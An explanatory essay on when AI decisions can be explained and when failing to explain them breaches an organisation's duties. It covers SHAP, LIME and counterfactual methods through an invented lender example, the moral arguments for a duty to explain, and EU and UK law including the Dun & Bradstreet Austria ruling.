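# Testing whether AI decisions can be explained, and when failing to explain them breaches an organisation's duties

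## What it means to explain an AI output

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to refuse loans, screen job applicants, price insurance and flag fraud. Explaining one of these results means telling a person, in terms they can follow, why the system produced it. This is often difficult because many models combine their inputs in ways that even their developers cannot work out by inspecting them. An organisation may have a duty to explain a result to its own reviewers, to the authorities that supervise it, or to the person affected. If it cannot give an explanation that a particular law or supervisor requires, it has a compliance gap, which is a specific duty it has not met for one output or system. A governance failure is the broader problem of having no working process for finding such gaps, making someone responsible for them and correcting them.

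AI is now in common use, at least in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, up from 17%. The organisation that applies a system to real cases (the deployer) is therefore often not the one that built it (the provider), and may have to explain results from a model whose inner workings it has never seen.

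### From data to decision

Developers build a scoring system from records of past cases, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. They fit a model to those records, which means adjusting the numbers inside it until its results match what happened as closely as possible. The deployer then enters the data of a new case, in which each item, such as income or age, is called a feature. The model combines the features and returns an output, which may be a score, a label such as "suspicious" or, with a language model, a piece of text. If the output is a score, the deployer compares it with a threshold that somebody has chosen. Some systems then issue the decision automatically, and in others an employee looks at the score and decides.

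People affect the result at several of these points, and an account of the model alone would miss their mistakes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Its score depends on more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of the questionnaires will contain an error. The score also leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges have to consider that separately, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

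Two people can make different decisions from the same output, even when it is correct. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a model that forecasts rainfall at a beach. One reader takes the forecast to mean almost no chance of rain and goes to the beach. A meteorologist sees an approaching cold front in the equations behind the same forecast and makes other plans.

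An invented lender makes the stages concrete. Its model starts every applicant at 10 and adds points for signs of risk:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 10 |
| Low income | +10 |
| High debt | +5 |
| Short credit history | +5 |
| Low income together with high debt | a further +20 |

The lender refuses everyone who scores above 30. One applicant has a low income, high debt and a short credit history, so she scores 50 and the lender refuses her. Statisticians call the further 20 points for having both a low income and high debt an interaction, which is an effect that two features have together but neither has alone. Applicants with both features score at least 45 and everyone else scores at most 25, so the lender refuses exactly those people who have both a low income and high debt. A short credit history raises the score but never changes the decision.

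### Explainability and interpretability

The field's two main terms, explainability and interpretability, have no agreed definitions. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. Such an explanation answers a "why" question, such as why the model recommended accepting a credit application. The paper defines interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at the output. An employee of the invented lender who can tell the applicant that her low income and high debt together pushed her over the limit has explained the output. An employee who has the table of points and can follow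 it can interpret the model. On these definitions, people can always explain a model they can interpret, and they can sometimes explain the outputs of a model they cannot interpret.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly reverses the FSI's definitions of the two words. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework that NIST is now revising, uses explainability for how a system made a decision, and interpretability for why it did so and what the decision means to the user. Broniatowski's report, to which NIST refers readers, illustrates this with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. The reversal is not exact because the FSI's definitions don't cover what an output means in light of the user's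 goals.

In their technical specification, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) acknowledge that the field's terminology is inconsistent and use "explainability" as an umbrella term instead of choosing between the definitions. The disagreement matters in practice because a contract or policy requirement for an "interpretable" system means different things under the FSI's definition and NIST's. Below, "explainability" and "interpretability" have the FSI's meanings.

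Both properties are matters of degree. A supervisor who examines a model may conclude that it is explainable "to a certain extent", in the words of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. How explainable it needs to be depends on the context and on who is asking.

It also depends on what needs explaining. A local explanation covers a single output, and a global explanation covers how the model behaves in general. The lender's table of points is global, while the statement that this applicant's income and debt led to her refusal is local. Local explanations can still expose a fault in the whole model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. Explanations of how it classified individual posts showed that it relied on words such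 as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. The model would therefore fail on texts from anywhere else, which its test accuracy did not show.

### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them directly. A decision tree is a set of if-then questions that lead to a result. A generalised additive model adds up the separate contributions of each feature. The lender's table is close to this type, but includes one interaction between features. Even a decision tree is readable only in principle if it has thousands of branches, because people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, according to a finding Rudin cites.

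According to Rudin, a model can be a black box, meaning that people cannot read it, either because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Disclosure could make a secret table of points readable. It would do little for a deep neural network because, as ISO/IEC note, millions of parameters are not usually intelligible even to someone with full access to them.

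Researchers disagree about whether organisations need black boxes at all. The usual defence is accuracy. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that on large modern datasets the most accurate models are often so complex that even experts struggle to interpret them. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns. A three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to interpret the results helped her team far more, because it let them find errors in the data and correct false assumptions about it.

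This evidence applies directly to lending and hiring, where data usually come in such tables. It is weaker for images, where Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains. Whichever approach is better, many deployers already use models that nobody can interpret, and they still have to explain them.

### Explaining a black box from outside

The usual recourse is a post hoc explanation, which someone produces after the output using a separate method. SHAP and LIME, two of the best-known methods, use feature attribution, which assigns each feature a positive or negative contribution to the output. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output.

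Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), named after the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) likens the features to the players and the prediction to the payout. The calculation starts from a reference case, a typical or average case that the method compares with the person's. In Lundberg and Lee's version, the starting point is the model's expected output when none of the person's features are known. The method then adds the person's features one at a time and records how far each moves the output. When features interact, the order affects these amounts, so the method averages over every possible order.

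The refused applicant's case shows why the averaging is necessary. The reference case is someone with none of the three risk signs, who scores 10. If low income is added before high debt, it contributes 10 points, and high debt then contributes 25, which is its own 5 plus the further 20 that applies when both are present. If high debt is added first, it contributes only 5, and low income then contributes 30. The averages are 20 for low income and 15 for high debt, while the short credit history contributes 5 in any order. These shares add up to 40, the difference between the reference score of 10 and the applicant's score of 50.

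Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they set two further conditions. A feature that is missing from the case must get no share, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes as much as before or more, that feature's share must not fall. They showed that only one way of calculating the shares satisfies all three conditions. Calculating them exactly can take a lot of computation. Three features that are either present or absent make 8 combinations, and twenty make more than a million, so practical versions of the method estimate the shares.

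LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro and colleagues, examines how a model behaves on cases similar to the one being explained, rather than accounting for the whole difference from a reference case. The software makes many altered copies of the case, runs each through the model and records the outputs. It then fits a simple model to these results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and counts the copies that most resemble the original most heavily. The feature weights in the simple model are the explanation. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

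For the refused applicant, removing the low income would lower the score by 30 points, removing the high debt would lower it by 25, and removing the short credit history would lower it by 5. A LIME fit that counted only these closest copies of her case would return those three numbers as its weights. They add up to 60, while the SHAP shares add up to 40. Neither result is wrong, because SHAP divides up the difference between this applicant and the reference case, while LIME measures the effect of small changes to her own case. Anyone who receives such numbers needs to know which of these two things they describe.

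A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest, that would have produced the other result, without giving shares or weights. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it with the example of a person who was refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. Finding a counterfactual requires no account of the model's internal logic, so a lender can give one without disclosing how its model works. Several counterfactuals may be true of the same case, and the smallest change is not always the most useful, since a person cannot change some features. The lender would have accepted the invented applicant if her income had been above the low band, which would have given her a score of 20, or if her debt had been lower, which would have given her 25. With a longer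 credit history she would have scored 45 and still been refused.

All these methods approximate or probe a model from outside, so they can lack faithfulness, meaning they can fail to identify what actually drove the output. NIST (2021) includes faithfulness among its four principles for explainable AI: a system should give reasons, the user should be able to understand them, they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended.

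Language models complicate explanation further. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe how such a model produces text by drawing each next token (a word or part of one) at random from the likely candidates, so the same input can yield different outputs. A language model can also write fluent, plausible reasons for its answer, but those reasons do not necessarily reflect how it reached the answer.

### Who needs the explanation

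Broniatowski writes that a designer has to ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?" Three audiences matter most for an organisation's duties, and they want to know different things.

An internal reviewer, such as the person in a bank who checks models independently of the team that built them, wants to know whether the model works for sound reasons and suits the bank's use of it. This mainly requires global explanation. A reviewer at the invented lender would ask why low income and high debt together add a further 20 points, whether past loans support this, and why the threshold is 30.

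A regulator asks whether the organisation understands the model well enough to answer for it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use in critical activities, so that supervisors can judge whether the outputs are appropriate and hold firms accountable. The regulator would want to know why the lender uses its rule and whether the rule leads to unlawful discrimination.

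The person affected by a decision has a narrower interest, in that one output. Wachter and colleagues distinguish three things an explanation can do for her: help her understand why the decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a different result in future. ISO/IEC add that an explanation for a loan applicant may do better to emphasise what she can understand and control, even if it is less faithful to the system's inner workings. This is reasonable if she wants to succeed next time, but it can work against her if she wants to contest the refusal. Suppose the lender's staff mistyped her income. An explanation that she would have got the loan with less debt is accurate about the model and helps her decide what to do next, but it doesn't reveal the error. To find it, she needs to see the income figure the lender entered.

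## When an output counts as unexplained

An output is unexplained, for a given person and purpose, if that person cannot get a true account of the decision that they can use and, if necessary, check. Five conditions can cause this, and people often confuse them although they need different remedies. None of them makes the output wrong. A lender may be right to refuse someone even if it cannot say why, and it may also give a full and honest account of a refusal that was mistaken.

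### Five conditions

In the plainest case, the organisation cannot produce any explanation. Suppose the invented lender drops its table of points and buys scores from a supplier, which returns one number per applicant and allows no further queries. The lender's staff cannot inspect the model or run altered copies of a case through it, as LIME requires. They can tell an applicant only that her score was too high. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes a real example from Washington, D.C., where the city introduced a complex proprietary model in 2009 to rate its teachers and used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. The teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

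An organisation that can query its model freely can nearly always produce an explanation, but the explanation may not match the model. Rudin points out that a simplified model which agrees with a black box in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. The simplified model's reasons can be false even where the two agree. Suppose 100 people apply to the lender, and it refuses the 20 who have both a low income and high debt. Of those 20, 17 also have a short credit history, as do 7 of the 80 people it accepts. An analyst who saw only the decisions might conclude that the lender refuses people with a short credit history. That rule would match the lender's decisions in 90 of the 100 cases, but it would give 17 people a false reason, because credit history never changes this lender's decisions.

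Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind. It approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two factors can look from outside as if it uses race.

A true explanation does not help someone who cannot understand it. If the lender sent the refused applicant her SHAP shares without telling her that they measure her distance from a reference case, one of its reviewers could use the numbers but she could not. An explanation in ordinary words can also fail. In Indiana's pilot programme to automate welfare eligibility decisions, denial notices gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. Vredenburgh quotes a state senator who said that claimants used to phone a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing,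 but now had nobody to call.

An explanation can also cover the model and leave out the rest of the decision. Suppose an applicant with a low income and a short credit history scores 25 in the lender's table, below the limit of 30, but a loan officer refuses him anyway because his job looks insecure. An accurate account of the 25 points does not explain the refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) notes that when a human has the final say, the person affected also needs to understand how that human used the model's recommendation. An employee can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one. Explaining only the model can also miss a mistyped income, because the model handles the wrong figure correctly.

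Even a complete explanation cannot be checked once the records behind it are gone. Suppose the refused applicant complains after eight months. The lender has kept its letter to her but has overwritten the income figure it used and replaced the model. Nobody can now establish whether the letter is accurate.

If the lender replaced its black box with a readable table, it would no longer need a simplified rule that might be false. It would still have to record why its loan officers depart from the score, write letters that applicants can follow, and keep the data for each case.

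### Compliance gaps and governance failures

An unexplained output is a compliance gap only if a law or a supervisor required the missing explanation. Vredenburgh contrasts two areas of US law. Creditors must give consumers the principal reasons for every adverse decision, while employers must justify a hiring practice under discrimination law once a troubling statistical pattern has appeared. A lender could therefore be in breach for failing to explain a score that an employer could lawfully leave unexplained until such a pattern appears.

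An organisation's governance fails when it has no process for dealing with such gaps, not whenever a single gap occurs. This is a working distinction that no statute lays down. It is useful because an organisation can close one gap by correcting a letter and still have no process for dealing with the next.

Suppose a lender has a duty to tell refused applicants the main reasons, and a software fault wrongly lists "short credit history" in one applicant's notice. Every week an employee who had no part in writing the notices compares a sample of them with the scores. She finds the false reason after nine days and reports it to the manager responsible. He sends the applicant a corrected notice, searches the other notices for the same fault and repairs the software. There is a gap, because the lender breached its duty to this applicant, but there is no governance failure, because the lender found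 and closed the gap through its own process.

A second lender has sent out notices for two years without ever comparing one with the model. This is a governance failure even though no gap is known. Every notice may be accurate, in which case there is no gap, but nobody at the lender knows whether they are, and an applicant or a regulator would probably be the first to notice a fault.

Many cases are less clear. A single gap can be evidence of a governance failure if it lasted for years, or if staff knew about it and nobody had the authority to act. A written policy of weekly checks is not a working process if nobody does the checks.

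In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of audit. In accreditation-based auditing, the auditor checks whether a system has suitable credentials, such as a certificate issued before purchase. In performance-based auditing, the auditor checks whether the system does its work properly, which takes periodic monitoring. They think credentials may be enough for a system that recommends products or ranks web pages, but that parole decisions and medical screening need both kinds of audit. A lender that relied only on its supplier's certificate would have no way of learning that its notices had begun to give false reasons.

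Responsibility for a model's predictions is easily lost when an organisation uses a model built by another company. Rudin observes that the companies that profit from black boxes are not necessarily responsible for the quality of individual predictions. Her example is a prisoner who could suffer for years because of one mistaken entry in a complicated risk score, while the company that built the score is unaffected. Perhaps nobody is responsible for such errors unless the organisation deploying the model has accepted that responsibility.

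### The argument for having to explain

The law settles which missing explanations are compliance gaps. It does not settle whether organisations ought to be able to explain their decisions where no statute yet requires it. The moral case that they should can be set out in three premises:

1. Whoever makes a decision that seriously affects a person must answer for it.
2. Answering for a decision requires giving the true reasons for it.
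3. An organisation that cannot obtain the true reasons for a decision cannot answer for it.

If all three hold, an organisation breaches a moral duty whenever it makes a serious decision using a system whose reasons it cannot obtain.

Vredenburgh bases the duty to answer on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to put their interests to decision-makers, plan so that they meet the rules, and have mistakes corrected. She thinks it matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and in which others hold power over them. In her view, such an interest supports a right only if it is weighty and under threat, the right protects it better than the alternatives would, and the burden the right imposes is tolerable. Low-stakes decisions fall outside the right. Seth Lazar makes a similar demand from political philosophy in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic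 Duties of Explanation*. He argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and warns that opaque systems may make this impossible.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. This weakens the first premise less than it seems to, because an organisation could answer to a court or a supervisor without owing every affected person an explanation. Their objection concerns who should receive the reasons, and a defender of the argument can concede a good deal on that point.

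### Whether answering requires true reasons

The second premise is easier to challenge, because people often fail to meet the standard it sets. Zerilli and colleagues collect evidence that human decision-makers are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. They quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers are more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed young applicant than for a dishevelled one. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents for something to support it. Young (2022) reports a related argument by the marketing researcher Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

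Zerilli and colleagues favour a right to explanation and object only to the demand that it should reach a system's inner workings. When Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, she can explain that she is saving to buy a house without describing the activity of her neurons. An insurer could explain a price at the same level. It could tell a driver that her night-time trips raised her predicted risk of an accident, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if 10% or less of her driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues want the standard to rise with the stakes of the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. However, they accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh go further in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, arguing that algorithms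 should already meet a higher standard than people in some situations.

The comparison with people narrows what "true reasons" can mean, but the reasons must still be true. The lender doesn't have to trace every calculation for the applicant, but it must name the factors that decided her case. "Short credit history" is false both at Mary's level of detail and at the level of the software. Loan officers also misreport their motives, which is a good reason to check them too.

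Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, challenges the premise on different grounds. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, which other means may serve better. For instance, an auditor can check whether a lender discriminates by comparing its refusal rates across groups, without understanding the model. Knowing how the model reached an output also may not justify that output. Pedeferri (2021), summarising *Against Interpretability*, reports Krishnan's comparison with a person who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes their neurons firing. Krishnan also says that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

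She is right that a cause is not a justification, and some defenders of explanation agree. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025), a conference paper on European law that is sceptical of explanation rights as they stand, argues that transparency must be tied to justification. The right Vredenburgh defends covers both the rule behind a decision and the main reasons for that rule. The invented lender would have to say that it refuses people who have both a low income and high debt, and then show from past loans why that rule is sensible.

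Group comparisons also cannot settle individual cases, because a model can perform similarly across groups and still treat one applicant wrongly. Huang and Grote distinguish what justifies using a model on everyone from what entitles one person to demand that a decision be revoked. Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh doubts that they would have known what the score meant or that they could object to it. She concludes that people need to know why an employer treats a test as relevant, because evidence of a problem alone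 is often not enough.

### Accuracy in place of reasons

Medicine provides the best evidence that a decision can be responsible without a full explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. On this view, an organisation can answer for an opaque system by showing that careful tests support its use. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports that several writers regard a preference for interpretability over accuracy as a possible "lethal prejudice", but the paper itself defends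 the value of interpretability in medicine.

Critics and defenders of opaque models disagree about the lesson of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the score to decide who could safely go without that treatment would have endangered them. The model's developers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of opaque models answer that the prediction was right for patients who received the usual care, and that the error would lie in using it for a different purpose. They recommend testing a system for one specific task and using it only for that task. This is sound advice, but someone first has to notice that the two tasks differ, which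 is much easier with a readable model.

The comparison with aspirin also has limits. A doctor who cannot explain how the drug works can still explain why she prescribed it: the patient was in pain, and aspirin relieves pain. A lender that says only "the model is usually right" has given no comparable reason for its decision about the applicant. The lender's mistakes are also harder to detect, because an applicant it wrongly refused never gets the chance to repay, whereas a doctor can see when a patient stays ill and count that as evidence against the treatment.

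Philosophers call the underlying position reliabilism, the view that a reliable process is enough to justify its results. *Beyond Transparency* develops a version of it for algorithms. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) object in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that reliability does not morally justify results in some high-stakes areas. Their objection seems right for refusals and penalties, where a person can reasonably ask what in her own case supports the result. It is less clear for a diagnosis, where the patient mainly wants a correct answer.

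Rudin's reply bears on the third premise because she denies that organisations usually have to choose. She says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. She discusses a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Interpretable models can take more expertise and computing effort to build, and Rudin accepts that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from useful work. But if an interpretable model would have performed as well, an organisation that cannot obtain the reasons for an output is in that position by choice.

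Vredenburgh would let organisations keep complex models in many cases if they explain them through simpler, high-level rules and give people free access to experts who can help. Rudin would object that such rules are approximations and will sometimes be false, which Vredenburgh partly concedes. When the stakes are high and a decision imposes harms or withholds entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply. When an institution distributes benefits, she allows more abstract explanations. Her position is more practical for deployers that already own a complex model, but it depends on someone testing whether the simple rule is true of the case being explained.

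### An opaque fraud detector and a secret rule

Suppose a bank's fraud detector examines 100,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent. It flags 250, of which 190 are fraudulent. The detector is right about 99.93% of all payments, which is a strong reason for the bank to use it. But 60 of the 250 flagged payments, or 24%, are legitimate, so a customer whose payment has been flagged learns little from the overall accuracy.

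The bank's response to a flag matters more than whether anyone can interpret the detector. If a flag only prompts an employee to call the customer and look at the evidence, the bank bases its decision on what the employee finds, and it can explain that. If a flag closes the account automatically, the bank can cite only the detector's record. The argument from the three premises is therefore a strong objection to automatic closure but hardly any objection to the phone call.

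The bank may also have good reason to keep some details from customers. Rudin doubts that secrecy stops people from gaming a system. She argues that a well-designed credit score would improve only if the borrower became more creditworthy, so publishing how it works should do good. Her argument is harder to apply to fraud, because a thief who learns which payments escape attention can imitate honest customers and keep stealing. This justifies withholding details from the public, but not from the bank's own reviewers or its supervisor.

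A simple rule kept secret raises the opposite problem. According to Rudin, COMPAS's documentation indicates that people could interpret the model if its owner disclosed it. Vredenburgh discusses an even simpler case, an Australian government system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker might earn $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. The system would count her as earning $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no income and properly claimed benefits, so she would appear to owe money.

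The third premise does not apply here, since the government could obtain the true reason at any time. The people who received the debt notices still had no answer, so the duty has to cover giving the reasons as well as having them. Vredenburgh reports that once public awareness campaigns had publicised the general method, people could correct mistaken debts without detailed information about their own notices. But someone whose recorded annual income was wrong would also have needed to see the figure used in her case.

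## What European and UK law entitles a person to know

Three European Union laws give people a right to an explanation of an automated or AI-assisted decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the oldest of the three, covers personal data in every sector, and the UK has its own version of it. The Consumer Credit Directive covers consumer loans, and the AI Act covers a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment. Each law applies under different conditions, so a single refusal may fall under several of them or none.

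| Law | When it applies | What the person can obtain | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences; usually also human intervention and a chance to contest | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give a view, and a review | 20 November 2026 |
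| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer's decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with significant effects that the person considers harmful | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally August 2026, but probably December 2027 or later in practice |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest | February 2026 |

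### The GDPR and the missing word

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about what the processing means for the person.

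Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes the conflicting readings. An appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave to different factors across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. An Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), thought people should also receive the reasons for their own result. On the narrower reading, the invented lender could send an applicant its table of points without telling her which of them had mattered in her case.

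### When a score is itself the decision

The word "solely" in Article 22 raised another difficulty, because the company that calculates a score is often not the one that refuses the customer. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, December 2023), a German lender had refused a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions. If that were right, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

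The CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender, in the words Górski quotes, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. If the invented lender buys scores from a supplier and refuses everyone above 30, the supplier has made an automated decision about those people and owes them an explanation. The supplier probably has not made such a decision if a loan officer weighs the score against payslips and often departs from it. A supplier may therefore need to ask its clients how they use its scores to find out what it owes to people it has never dealt with.

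### The case of Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The CJEU settled most of the argument about content on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that it did not have to disclose anything more because of a trade secret.

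The company had sent CK only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. There were also clear signs that this information was false, because the score suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had breached the GDPR, since it had neither given her meaningful information nor properly explained why it could not. That ruling became final, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had done enough, even though the company had told CK nothing more. She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court.

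That court appointed an expert to help decide what the company had to disclose. The expert said the company had to disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

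The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The judges reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest automated decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. The company therefore had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she could understand which of her data it had used. The complexity of the processing did not excuse the company. After this ruling, a company would find it hard to defend an explanation that covers only its model's general weights.

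The CJEU considered that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, even if complete and accurate, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have discharged the duty to CK by itself. The invented lender's four-line table of points, however, is hardly a complex formula, so the lender might satisfy the judgment by sending the table with a sentence or two about how it applies to the applicant.

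The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. The CJEU did not require this form, and a single counterfactual may leave out too much. If the lender told the invented applicant only "We would have accepted you with less debt", she would not learn that it also used her income and her credit history.

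The CJEU held that checking for errors, such as a mistyped income, falls under a different part of Article 15, which entitles people to the personal data itself. An applicant who suspects an error should therefore ask for both the explanation and the data. CK also had a claim to the profile the phone operator had received. If the Vienna court confirmed that this profile differed from what the company had sent her, the company would have to explain the difference.

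A company that regards part of the explanation as a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would expose other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have done. An Austrian statute generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. The bank with the fraud detector could still ask to keep some details from a customer, but the authority or the court would decide.

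The Vienna court had also asked whether the person must be able to verify the explanation. The CJEU did not give CK a right to everything she would need to test the company's explanation herself. Because the explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", a false one is a breach, but often only an authority, a court or an expert with access to the model will be able to discover that it is false.

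### What makes an explanation insufficient

The judgment contains no checklist, but its reasoning implies one. For a solely automated decision, an explanation is insufficient if any of the following is true:

| Defect | Example from the invented lender |
|---|---|
| It describes a procedure other than the one the organisation applied | The letter blames a short credit history, which never changes the lender's decisions |
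| It does not show which of the person's data the organisation used | The letter mentions only "information in your application" |
| It consists of a complex formula or algorithm | The lender replaces its table with a neural network and sends the code |
| It recounts every step of the processing | The lender sends a forty-page log of the calculation |
| An ordinary reader could not follow it | The letter lists SHAP shares without saying what they measure |
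| It gives the person nothing specific to contest | The letter refers to her "overall risk profile" |
| It offers the system's complexity as a reason for saying no more | The letter states that the model is too advanced to summarise |
| It leaves out a claimed trade secret that no authority or court has seen | The lender withholds its threshold on its own decision |

An adequate explanation can still be short. The lender could write that it used the applicant's income, debt and credit history, that it refuses everyone with both a low income and high debt, and that it would have accepted her if her income had been higher or her debt lower. If it enclosed the figures it had recorded for her, she could also check them.

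### Decisions in which a person takes part

A lender can often avoid these duties by having an employee make the decision, if the employee does more than approve the score. In the earlier example, the loan officer's decision to refuse a man with 25 points because his job looked insecure would probably fall outside Article 22. The new Consumer Credit Directive covers such cases because, as Górski points out, Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data.

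The consumer can ask for human intervention, express a view, and have the lender review both the assessment and its decision on the credit. The lender must also give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. According to *The Hollow Explanation*, a blog essay (SmarterArticles, 2026), member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and its provisions apply from 20 November 2026. Because it is a directive, borrowers rely on their own country's version of it.

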